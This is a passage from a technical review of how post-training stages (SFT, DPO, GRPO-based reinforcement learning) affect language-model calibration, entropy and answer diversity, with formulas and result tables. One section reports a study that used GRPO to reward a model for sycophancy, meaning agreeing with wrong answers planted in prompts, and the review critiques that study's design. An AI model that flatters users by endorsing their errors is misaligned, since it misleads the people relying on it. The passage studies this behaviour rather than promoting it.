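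The newer evidence against DPO also comes from only one recipe. Nakkiran et al. and Liu used slightly different versions of the Zephyr recipe on Mistral 7B. They measured different properties and both saw a large change at the DPO stage, but because they share a recipe, their results are not two independent cases.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared two branches of Olmo 3 7B that go through the same stages with different data. The SFT examples came from only two teacher models in the Think branch, which writes out its reasoning, and from a wider range of sources in the Instruct branch. The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and used a model that turns sentences into vectors to measure how much the final answers differed in meaning.

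*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens a model is effectively choosing among, in OLMo 2 models writing stories. The table shows these results beside Liu's. The drops for Mistral and Olmo 3 are percentages of the base model's value.

| Source | Lineage | Measure | Drop at SFT | Drop at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Mistral 7B | Token-level entropy | 10% | 24% |
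| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think | Variety in meaning | 62% | 4% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Variety in meaning | 38% | 23% |
| *Beyond Surface Alignment* | OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| *Beyond Surface Alignment* | OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor | 14.9% | 25.6% |

No single training stage is always the main cause of lost variety. In Olmo 3 Think, DPO removed little because SFT had already removed most of the variety. SFT for the Instruct branch started from the Think SFT model and restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, so the same training objective reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another. The two branches ended with 38% and 34% of the base model's variety.

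The amount of SFT, the range of its data and the order of the stages thus explain much of the disagreement. Model size may also matter, since SFT caused the larger drop in OLMo 2 7B and DPO caused the larger drop in OLMo 2 13B. *Beyond Surface Alignment* again reports the largest drop at SFT in another set of released models. DPO and PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) then caused similar further drops. Repeated rounds of DPO preserved some variety.

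### Whether the measurements explain the disagreement

Part of the dispute comes from treating different measurements as the same. Less variety does not necessarily mean worse calibration, because a model also loses variety when it stops giving wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of variety among correct answers by looking only at correct responses. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the lost variety on MBPP, a set of programming tasks, but 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

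The Olmo 3 and OLMo 2 results show at which stages the distributions narrowed, but not where calibration was lost, because lower entropy alone is not overconfidence. The direct comparisons of calibration error across stages come from Zhu and colleagues' LLaMA models and Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral lineage. Huang and colleagues studied a Llama 3.1 8B lineage in which SFT lowered the entropy and preference training then widened the gap between the top logit and the other logits. In their account, both stages contribute to confident errors.

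How researchers measure confidence can change whether tuning seems harmful. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) compared base and tuned versions of open models on five benchmarks. It took confidence from the full text of each option, the least likely token in that text, or the option's letter. Besides ECE, it used static calibration error, which checks the probabilities of every option, not only the top one, and averages the results.

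When Oh and Hwang scored each answer by its full text, expected calibration error (ECE) improved after tuning in some cases, including Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU and OLMo 7B on HellaSwag, but static calibration error in those cases rose or hardly changed. When they scored each answer by its least likely token, static calibration error fell by 1% to 6% after tuning for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on two benchmarks. When they scored each answer by its letter, static calibration error rose for every model on every benchmark.

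Oh and Hwang conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration under stricter conditions, when models are scored on answer letters instead of answer text. Scoring letters avoids a real problem, because options such as "2.2x10^11 kg" and "2.2x10^14 kg" have nearly the same text. But it is not a stricter test for someone who needs the probability of a full answer, because it measures something else. It is safer to conclude that tuning reliably harms the calibration of answer letters, while its effect on text scores depends on the model and the task. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuning harmed letter calibration in all six pairs they tested.

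This comparison covers only base models and finished tuned models, so it cannot show which stage is responsible. Zhu and colleagues found that SFT harmed calibration and RLHF did little harm even when they used answer letters on MMLU, so the use of other readings elsewhere does not fully explain their result. Oh and Hwang's results with letters also suggest that the recipe matters, since OLMo 7B had the largest relative increase in error on all the benchmarks and Qwen2 72B had the smallest. None of these studies separated the effect of the objective from that of the data. Doing so would require training one base model with SFT and with DPO on the same preferred answers, changing the weights by similar amounts, and measuring calibration in the same way after each.

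## Training runs that reward correct final answers

Researchers who run reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) themselves can record entropy and accuracy throughout training, not only before and after. Accuracy usually rises in these runs while token-level entropy falls, quickly at first and then slowly. Researchers disagree about whether the fall in entropy produces the gains, limits them or accompanies them without affecting them. They also disagree about whether RLVR changes which answer a model ranks first or only makes the model give the answer it already ranked first more often.

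### One update, step by step

Most of these runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. For each problem, the model writes several responses, often eight. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. The training code then computes an advantage for each response:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

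If two of eight responses are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, even tokens in a faulty step that happened to lead to the right answer. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight responses are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem does not affect the update.

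Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, work out what this does to the logits at one position. Suppose the model samples token v, which has probability π(v), and the response gets an advantage of A. With a learning rate of η, the logit of v changes by ηA(1 − π(v)), and the logit of every other token u changes by −ηAπ(u). Averaged over the tokens the model might have sampled, the logit of v changes by

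η π(v) [A(v) − Ā],

where Ā is the average advantage of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This is the rule behind Sinha and colleagues' argument about collapse: a rare token gains slowly, even if it does better than average.

Penalising a wrong token raises the logits of all the others, and the increase is largest for those that were already likely. If the most likely alternative is also wrong, the penalty makes it more probable.

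### The covariance law

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, use this kind of rule to explain why entropy falls. If each logit changes by a small amount Δz, the probability of token a changes by π(a) times the difference between its own Δz and the average Δz. Putting this into the formula for entropy gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a)),

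where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the model's own distribution. Entropy falls if the logits that rise most belong to tokens that were already likely. Since advantages average zero, Δz is η π(a)A(a), and the law becomes

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a)A(a)).

If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the likelier one is right, the average reward is 0.8. The rewards for the two answers are 0.2 above and 0.8 below that average. This example leaves out the division by the standard deviation. With a learning rate of η, the answers' logits change by 0.16η and −0.16η, and entropy falls by about 0.071η. If the other answer is right, the signs reverse and entropy rises by about the same amount. In a calibrated model, the likelier answer is right on 80% of such questions, so entropy falls by about 0.043η on average.

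Cui and colleagues treat a high covariance early in training as a sign that the model's confidence is well calibrated. However, the covariance is positive whenever more likely responses tend to earn higher rewards, so a model that ranks responses well would have a positive covariance even if its probabilities were badly wrong.

Under the law, entropy can also rise while a model learns. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a wrong answer starts with probability 0.9 and the right one with 0.1. Multiplying the odds of the right answer by nine makes the two equally likely and raises entropy from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. A second update of the same size raises the right answer's probability to 0.9, which reverses the original ranking and returns entropy to 0.325 nats.

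The derivation assumes that every token in every context has its own adjustable logit, but a real network shares its weights across contexts. Cui and colleagues tested the law by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was higher on easier problems.

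*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the first form of the law on saved versions of models from 11 training runs. The law correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between versions, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. This is good evidence for the link between logit changes and entropy, but it doesn't test whether advantages predict the logit changes.

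### Does the model trade entropy for reward?

Cui and colleagues also propose a formula that relates a model's accuracy R on test problems to its token-level entropy H during training:

R = −a exp(H) + b.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy would be 0.16 at an entropy of 1 nat, 0.37 at 0.5 nats and 0.50 at zero. The accuracy at zero entropy, b − a, would be the highest that training could achieve.

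This formula was fitted to mathematics and programming runs with 11 base models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The runs used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted final accuracy to within about 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. Three algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

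The formula is useful for forecasting, but a close fit does not show that the model gains accuracy by losing entropy. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could relate them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other models and training data have produced different entropy patterns, so the relation is not universal.

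A better test is to keep entropy from falling and see whether accuracy still improves. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 math problems. They added an entropy bonus whenever the model's entropy fell below its level before training, and increased the bonus for as long as entropy stayed too low. After an early dip, entropy fluctuated around its original value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus. Lower entropy was therefore not necessary for the model to improve.

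Cui and colleagues' own remedies act on the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a small share of these tokens out of each update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, describes a run with Clip-Cov in which entropy stabilised, drifting down only from about 0.73 to 0.64. The method can also fail. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and only 1% still contained a final answer in the required format.

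### Entropy collapse and calibration

Jin and colleagues also varied the entropy term to see how it affected confidence. They compared ordinary GRPO with two runs that rewarded entropy and one that penalised it. They measured confidence as the average log-probability per token, computed separately for right and wrong responses.

Before training, the model generally gave correct responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap. Penalising entropy made these changes larger, and rewarding it made them smaller. Across the four runs, those with more entropy collapse tended to be more overconfident. Because the researchers deliberately varied the entropy term, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across finished models would be.

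Jin and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated model should give right responses higher probabilities than wrong ones, but that property is closer to confidence ranking, so the measure is not a calibration error. A narrower gap also doesn't prove that the ranking got worse. Suppose right responses have an average log-probability of −0.40 and wrong ones −0.60, and training halves every log-probability. The averages become −0.20 and −0.30, so the gap is half as wide, but every response keeps its place in the order and the AUROC is unchanged. The results show that confidence rises on wrong responses as well as right ones, but not how much less well it separates them.

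Jin and colleagues identify tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse. This fits the update rule, because most tokens the model samples are already likely, and rewarding them takes probability from all the alternatives. To counter the collapse, they change the weight of these tokens in the training loss.

Their experiments with clipping show that negative advantages also affect entropy. GRPO limits how far one batch of responses can move a token's probability. By default, it stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that probability has risen by 20%. A token at 0.01 can therefore reach only about 0.012, while one at 0.80 can reach 0.96. Raising this limit to 28% prevented the collapse and increased entropy. Raising the limit on decreases to 28% produced the deepest collapse of all the settings, because rare tokens in wrong responses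 could lose more of their probability.

Entropy fell further when the training set contained fewer problems, and a set of similar problems usually lowered it more than a random set of the same size. Yet a model trained on about 600 problems was about as accurate as one trained on all 17,000.

### Tokens and answers

Most of these results concern token-level entropy. Wu and colleagues' comparison of ProRL with its starting model was one of five such comparisons. Token-level entropy rose in that comparison, while answer-level entropy fell. The table gives averages over five sets of math problems before and after RLVR, with entropy in nats.

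| Model | Accuracy (%) | Token-level entropy | Answer-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| AceReason 7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason 14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |
| DAPO 32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

Answer-level entropy fell for every model on every problem set, whereas token-level entropy rose in two models and fell in three. The two measures can also rank models differently. AceReason 7B and Skywork-OR1 7B started from the same model, but Skywork ended with lower token-level entropy and higher answer-level entropy than AceReason.

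Response length does not explain the two increases, because the average length fell from 10,422 to 6,479 tokens in ProRL and rose from 1,426 to 4,989 in DAPO 32B. Multiplying length by token-level entropy gives a rough figure for the entropy of a whole response, which fell by about a quarter in ProRL and rose more than fivefold in DAPO 32B. DAPO 32B therefore writes much more varied solutions than before but reaches fewer different answers.

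A narrower spread of answers is an improvement if probability shifts to the right answer, but on very hard problems it usually doesn't. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, sampled 256 responses per question from two small Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR. Entropy fell consistently across levels of difficulty, measured by how often the original model was right. But on training questions where the 1.5-billion-parameter model initially gave at most four right responses out of 256, its success rate rose by only about half a percentage point. Nearly all the concentration on these questions must therefore have been among wrong responses.

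Such questions rarely affect the updates directly. If a model answers a question correctly 4 times in 256, all eight responses in a group are wrong 88% of the time, so the advantages are zero. If it answers correctly 65 times in 256, this happens only 10% of the time. Kim and colleagues argue that updates driven by easier questions change weights the model also uses on hard ones. The model then becomes more certain about questions on which it has received almost no feedback, which is one way RLVR can cause confident errors.

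### Where in a response the entropy lies

An average over tokens also hides large differences between positions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy at more than a million positions in solutions by Qwen3-8B. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions and above 0.672 nats at only 20%. The low-entropy positions were mostly the ends of words, pieces of code or parts of formulas. The high-entropy positions often held words that set the direction of the argument, such as "however", "suppose" or "since".

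To see whether RLVR changes this pattern, Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model and had the trained model write solutions to six sets of problems. They then computed the entropy at each position under both models. After 1,360 training steps, the 20% of positions with the highest entropy under each model still overlapped by 86.67%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Entropy tended to rise most where it was already high.

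This is consistent with the entropy collapse in other runs, because Wang and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with an upper clipping limit of 28%. Jin and colleagues found that the same limit raises entropy. Whether token-level entropy falls under RLVR therefore depends on training details that have little to do with the reward.

The few high-entropy positions seem to matter most for learning. When Wang and colleagues updated Qwen3-32B using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, it scored 63.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.8% when they used all tokens. The benefit was smaller in the 14-billion-parameter model and almost absent in the 8-billion one. Using only the other 80% of tokens made the smallest model perform much worse.

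### Six objectives at two model sizes

Yu and colleagues compared six RLVR objectives under otherwise equal conditions. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, with eight responses per problem. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, when the model always picks its most probable next token. It also shows the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled responses is right.

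| Objective | 3B, single answer (%) | 3B, any of 64 (%) | 7B, single answer (%) | 7B, any of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.6 | 92.8 | 36.0 | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 93.0 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 77.2 | 92.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 72.8 | – |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 68.6 | 94.0 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 73.2 | 94.8 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

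Objectives that kept more entropy did not always reach higher accuracy. In the 3-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy but did not reach the best accuracy.

Much of the ranking by accuracy may be noise, since Yu and colleagues ran each objective only once at each size and several of their other test sets have only 30 or 40 problems. The GTPO results are more convincing. GTPO drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training, yet its single-answer accuracy was within three points of GRPO's at both sizes. With repeated sampling, however, it solved fewer problems than the starting model and fewer than any other objective with a reported result.

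Yu and colleagues explain why total entropy is a poor guide by splitting it into parts. If p is the chance that a response is right, the entropy of the model's full responses to a question is

H = h(p) + p H(right) + (1 − p) H(wrong),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the response will be right. The other two terms contain the entropy among right responses and among wrong ones.

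Entropy can fall during training because the model makes fewer mistakes, because it concentrates on fewer correct solutions, or both. Suppose a model is right half the time, with four equally likely solutions when it is right and a hundred equally likely ones when it is wrong. Its entropy is 3.69 nats. If training raises its accuracy to 90% and changes nothing else, entropy drops to 2.03 nats, although the four right solutions are still equally likely.

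The researchers also grouped correct solutions by mathematical strategy. All the trained models used a narrower range of strategies than the starting model, with an effective number of strategies between 84% and almost 100% of the starting model's. Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems within 64 attempts, but this correlation is based on only six models at one size and five at the other.

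Wrong responses had higher token-level entropy than right ones in all 12 trained models. This could be just because wrong responses come mostly from harder questions, so Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 40 to 57 questions per model with at least eight right and eight wrong responses each. Wrong responses again had higher entropy in all 12 models, and the difference was statistically clear in all but the two GTPO models, which had almost no entropy left. RLVR thus usually leaves some information about correctness in the token probabilities, even when average entropy is low.

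### New rankings or the same favourites?

If RLVR only sharpened a model's distribution over final answers, the most common answer to each question would stay the same. The model would give that answer more often, and its single-response accuracy could rise only as far as the accuracy of its most common answers. Kim and colleagues' results on MATH500 provide a test of this.

| Model | Single response (%) | Most common of 256 (%) | Any of 256 (%) |
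|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, before | 60.6 | 72.0 | 97.2 |
| After RLVR | 74.2 | 80.8 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before | 54.9 | 76.5 | 95.8 |
| After RLVR | 63.6 | 79.5 | 95.8 |

In the smaller model, a single response after training was more accurate (74.2%) than the most common answer before training (72.0%), so sharpening cannot explain the whole gain. After training, the most common answer was correct on a net 44 more of the 500 questions. In the larger model, the net gain was only 15 questions, and sharpening could account for most of the improvement. RLVR therefore improved option ranking in both models, but by much less in the larger one.

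Some of this reordering may come from format. Wu and colleagues found that base models often wrote usable answers in a format the checking program did not accept. A model that learns the accepted format will appear to rank the right answer higher.

Kim and colleagues offer further evidence that RLVR does more than repeat existing successes. When they fine-tuned the smaller base model on its own correct responses to the training problems, test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%, compared with 74.2% when they used the RLVR model's correct responses. They conclude that RLVR produced responses that were absent from the base model's distribution. The experiment shows that the RLVR model's responses were better training material, but they could still have been in the base model's distribution and very rare.

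Much of the debate relies on the last column of the table, pass@256. If a model is right with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An answer with a probability of 0.01 therefore appears at least once in 256 attempts 92% of the time. If training raises that probability to 0.60, the answer becomes the model's most likely one, but its pass@256 rises only from 0.92 to almost 1. A flat pass@256 shows that RLVR has made few new problems solvable within 256 attempts, but it provides very little evidence about how the model ranks its options.

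Kim and colleagues also argue that RLVR sacrifices accuracy on the hardest questions. Of the 18 test questions that the smaller base model answered correctly one to four times in 256, three had no correct responses after training. Chance would produce about the same result, because a question with a true success rate of 2 in 256 has a 13% chance of no successes in a new sample of 256. Two or three of 18 such questions would therefore drop to zero even if the model had not changed. Four of the 18 moved to a higher group.

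Wu and colleagues have stronger evidence of losses because they used more questions and up to 8,192 attempts at each math problem. A second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Losses also outnumbered gains in the other RLVR models Wu and colleagues tested, though by only 23 to 8 in AceReason 14B. Chance alone would produce both gains and losses, but it would not make losses more common in every model.

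Very large samples have a different weakness, because their correct answers can include lucky guesses. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly hit it within 8,192 attempts. The starting models have higher answer-level entropy and try more different answers, which gives them more chances to be right by luck. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may accept a correct answer without correct reasoning.

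The results also vary by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's success rate on one attempt was 96%, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored higher than its starting model on one attempt (28% against 4%) but lower after 1,024 (30% against 40%).

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the evidence that models lose ability with the evidence that they gain it, using a two-stage theory. Early in training, the model mostly samples common tokens that already work fairly well. These gain probability, while the probability of a better but rare token hardly changes. Later, the common tokens stop gaining probability. If the model then samples the better token, it receives an above-average reward and can overtake the common ones. On this account, ability shrinks at first, then expands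 if training continues long enough.

Wu and colleagues found a different order during a DAPO run. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, a set of science and math problems, the number of questions solved within 256 attempts rose slightly at some points but ended below its starting level. On OlympiadBench, the share solved fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. The run lasted only 300 steps, so it may not have reached the second stage, but they found no sign that longer training restores what the model loses.

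### A reward for agreeing with mistakes

RLVR improves rankings only if the reward favours the right answers. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested the opposite case by using GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a wrong answer planted in the prompt. The reward was 1 for agreeing with the planted answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 extra for confident wording. Sahoo then measured the probabilities of the answer letters on 1,000 MMLU questions.

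ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which is not the collapse in calibration that the paper's title describes. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 38% of the time. Accuracy fell from 55.6% to 54.9%. An ordinary SFT run on correct answers to trivia questions gave nearly the same results, with an ECE of 0.099 and an accuracy of 53.9%.

The training was probably too weak to be a real test. It lasted 750 steps, and the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training began. Training also included a KL penalty with β = 0.1. At the optimum under this penalty, a reward gap of 2 would multiply the odds of agreeing by e^20, or almost 500 million, so the model must have stopped very far from that optimum. A model could also learn to agree with users without changing the answers it gives when nobody suggests one. Measuring calibration on questions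 that include a planted answer would test the effect of this reward more directly.

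## Whether confidence still separates right from wrong answers in released models

Surveys of finished chat models can test whether someone who double-checks only the lowest-confidence answers would catch most of the mistakes. The models differ in size, pretraining data, fine-tuning and chat format all at once, so these surveys can't isolate the effect of any one training stage.

### Fourteen chat models on multiple-choice questions

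Plaut and colleagues were the first to show on a broad range of chat models that confidence can rank answers well even when it is badly calibrated. They tested 12 open models and two from OpenAI on ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. They phrased each question two ways, for a total of almost 600,000 prompts. For each model, they computed the AUROC of the answer letter's probability separately for each dataset and phrasing, then averaged the ten values. The table shows ten of the 14 models.

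| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7 | 0.601 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6 | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2 | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | 0.616 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0 | 0.675 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (r = 0.83). Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and their calibration error did not correlate significantly with accuracy (r = −0.21, p = 0.47). Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the uncertainty information in a model's probabilities but does not erase it. They expect that as models improve, their confidence will predict correctness better but will not become better calibrated.

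The correlation between accuracy and AUROC depends heavily on the weakest and strongest models. Among the eight models with accuracies between 52% and 69%, the correlation is about −0.12. Mixtral and SOLAR are the clearest exceptions to the overall trend. SOLAR is as accurate as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than that of Llama 2 13B, which is 20 points less accurate. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its confidence is useful, unless the accuracy is very low or very high.

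Mixtral and SOLAR are also the only models in which the raw logit of the chosen letter had a higher AUROC than its probability. The difference was large only in SOLAR (0.652 for the logit and 0.599 for the probability). Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the softmax discards the overall level of the logits. In SOLAR, that level seems to carry some information about correctness.

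The survey's 14 models are too few to establish that accuracy and calibration are uncorrelated. The observed correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.36, so more accurate models may still tend to be better calibrated.

How well confidence separates right from wrong answers depends on the questions as well as the model. Average AUROC was 0.719 on ARC-Challenge, 0.678 on HellaSwag and only 0.579 on WinoGrande, although the models were about as accurate on WinoGrande as on HellaSwag. Plaut and colleagues suspect that WinoGrande's deliberately tricky sentences explain its low score, but GPT-4 Turbo still reached 0.777 on them.

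### Why GPT-4 looked well calibrated on medical exams

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reports how GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did on official practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time. Nori and colleagues suggest that calibration may improve with scale.

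The "GPT-4 Technical Report" found that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated than its own base model. Nori and colleagues compared GPT-4 with an older chat model instead, so their finding that GPT-4 was better calibrated is consistent with the report.

It is harder to reconcile with the survey of 14 models. Part of the discrepancy comes from the large gap in accuracy between GPT-4, which answered 84% to 87% of the medical questions correctly, depending on the exam and the prompt, and GPT-3.5, which answered 49% to 59% correctly. If both models had given every answer a probability of 0.96, GPT-4 would have been overconfident by about 0.10 and GPT-3.5 by about 0.40. GPT-4 would have looked far better calibrated without being any better at telling which of its answers were right.

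GPT-4's confidence was still somewhat informative, since answers to which it assigned a probability of 0.96 were right more often than its answers overall. GPT-3.5's answers at that probability were right about as often as its answers overall, so a high probability from GPT-3.5 was little help in judging whether an answer was right.

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. ECE then falls as models become more accurate, unless their confidence rises by the same amount. In the 14-model survey, average confidence must have risen by about as much as accuracy, or the calibration error would have fallen much more clearly. Two models on one exam are too few to show which pattern is typical.

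### Eighty models on harder questions

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They asked 80 models to answer MMLU-Pro questions with a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence percentage. Their token-based confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response.

By this measure, calibration error falls steeply as accuracy rises, from 0.745 in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 15% accuracy to 0.074 in GPT-4.1 with 79%. The table shows why this improvement is weaker evidence than it seems against the prediction that calibration would not improve. It covers the post-trained Qwen3 models and adds a second measure, the share of ten further samples that give the same answer.

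| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | ECE, tokens | AUROC, tokens | ECE, agreement | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.248 | 0.579 | 0.570 | 0.334 | 0.628 |
| 1.7B | 0.399 | 0.539 | 0.616 | 0.299 | 0.698 |
| 4B | 0.529 | 0.418 | 0.654 | 0.258 | 0.735 |
| 8B | 0.587 | 0.363 | 0.572 | 0.226 | 0.734 |
| 14B | 0.632 | 0.292 | 0.700 | 0.178 | 0.768 |
| 32B | 0.697 | 0.149 | 0.688 | 0.082 | 0.817 |

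Accuracy nearly triples from the smallest model to the largest, but accuracy plus token-based ECE stays between 0.83 and 0.95. If the models are overconfident throughout, this sum is their average confidence, which therefore stayed high while accuracy rose. Much of the overconfidence would probably return on harder questions, where accuracy is lower. A geometric mean of token probabilities over a whole response is especially likely to stay high regardless of accuracy, because it mostly reflects how predictable the wording is.

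The results on confidence ranking better support the prediction of Plaut and colleagues. When confidence is measured by agreement between samples, AUROC rises from 0.628 to 0.817 across the Qwen3 models, with a negligible dip at 8B. With the token-based measure, AUROC rises less regularly, and in some families it does not follow accuracy at all. GPT-4.1 is more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini (79% against 76%) but has a lower AUROC (0.684 against 0.727).

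Tao and colleagues also report that post-training improved both calibration and AUROC in Qwen3, the opposite of what most paired tests on answer letters found. Their method may explain the difference. Base models have trouble with prompts that demand a fixed format, and the researchers discarded the responses they couldn't parse, an average of 17% of responses. Post-training also makes the model more accurate at this task, which by itself lowers the ECE of an overconfident model.

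### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

Zenn and Geiping (2026) partly replicated the link between accuracy and ranking in *When are likely answers right?*. They tested Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on six benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, programming and instruction following. For each model and benchmark, they sorted the responses by log-probability into ten equal groups and correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. This correlation tended to be stronger where the model was more accurate (r = 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones).

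A correlation over groups of responses can make a weak signal look strong, because averaging within each group removes most of the noise. If accuracy rises steadily from 55% for a model's least likely responses to 65% for its most likely ones, the correlation over groups is 1, but the AUROC is only about 0.53. The near-perfect correlation that Zenn and Geiping found on MATH500 therefore doesn't mean that probability separates right from wrong answers nearly perfectly.

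They also compared several responses to the same question and found a weak, inconsistent link between probability and correctness. Probability can therefore help identify questions a model is likely to get wrong, but it is a poor guide to which of several responses to one question is right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate their chance of success before each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most had an AUROC above 0.5. AUROC did not generally improve in newer and larger Llama and GPT models. Newer and larger Claude models tended to have a higher AUROC and to be less overconfident, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

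Working on a task did not reliably help either. Barkan and colleagues had ten models fix bugs in real software projects and asked for a new confidence estimate after every step. The final estimate had a significantly higher AUROC than the first in only four models. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

In another experiment, models could accept or decline nine tasks in a row, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose tasks on which the model had an even chance of success. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth task than on the first, mainly because experience of failure had taught them to accept fewer tasks. Their AUROC rose only slightly, meaning they did not get much better at telling which tasks they would fail.

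These results show that better models do not automatically predict their own performance better. They do not refute the pattern in the 14-model survey, because an estimate made before a task differs from the probability of an answer already given. The models also gave their estimates with reasoning turned off, except in the software task, because they could otherwise have solved a short problem before estimating.

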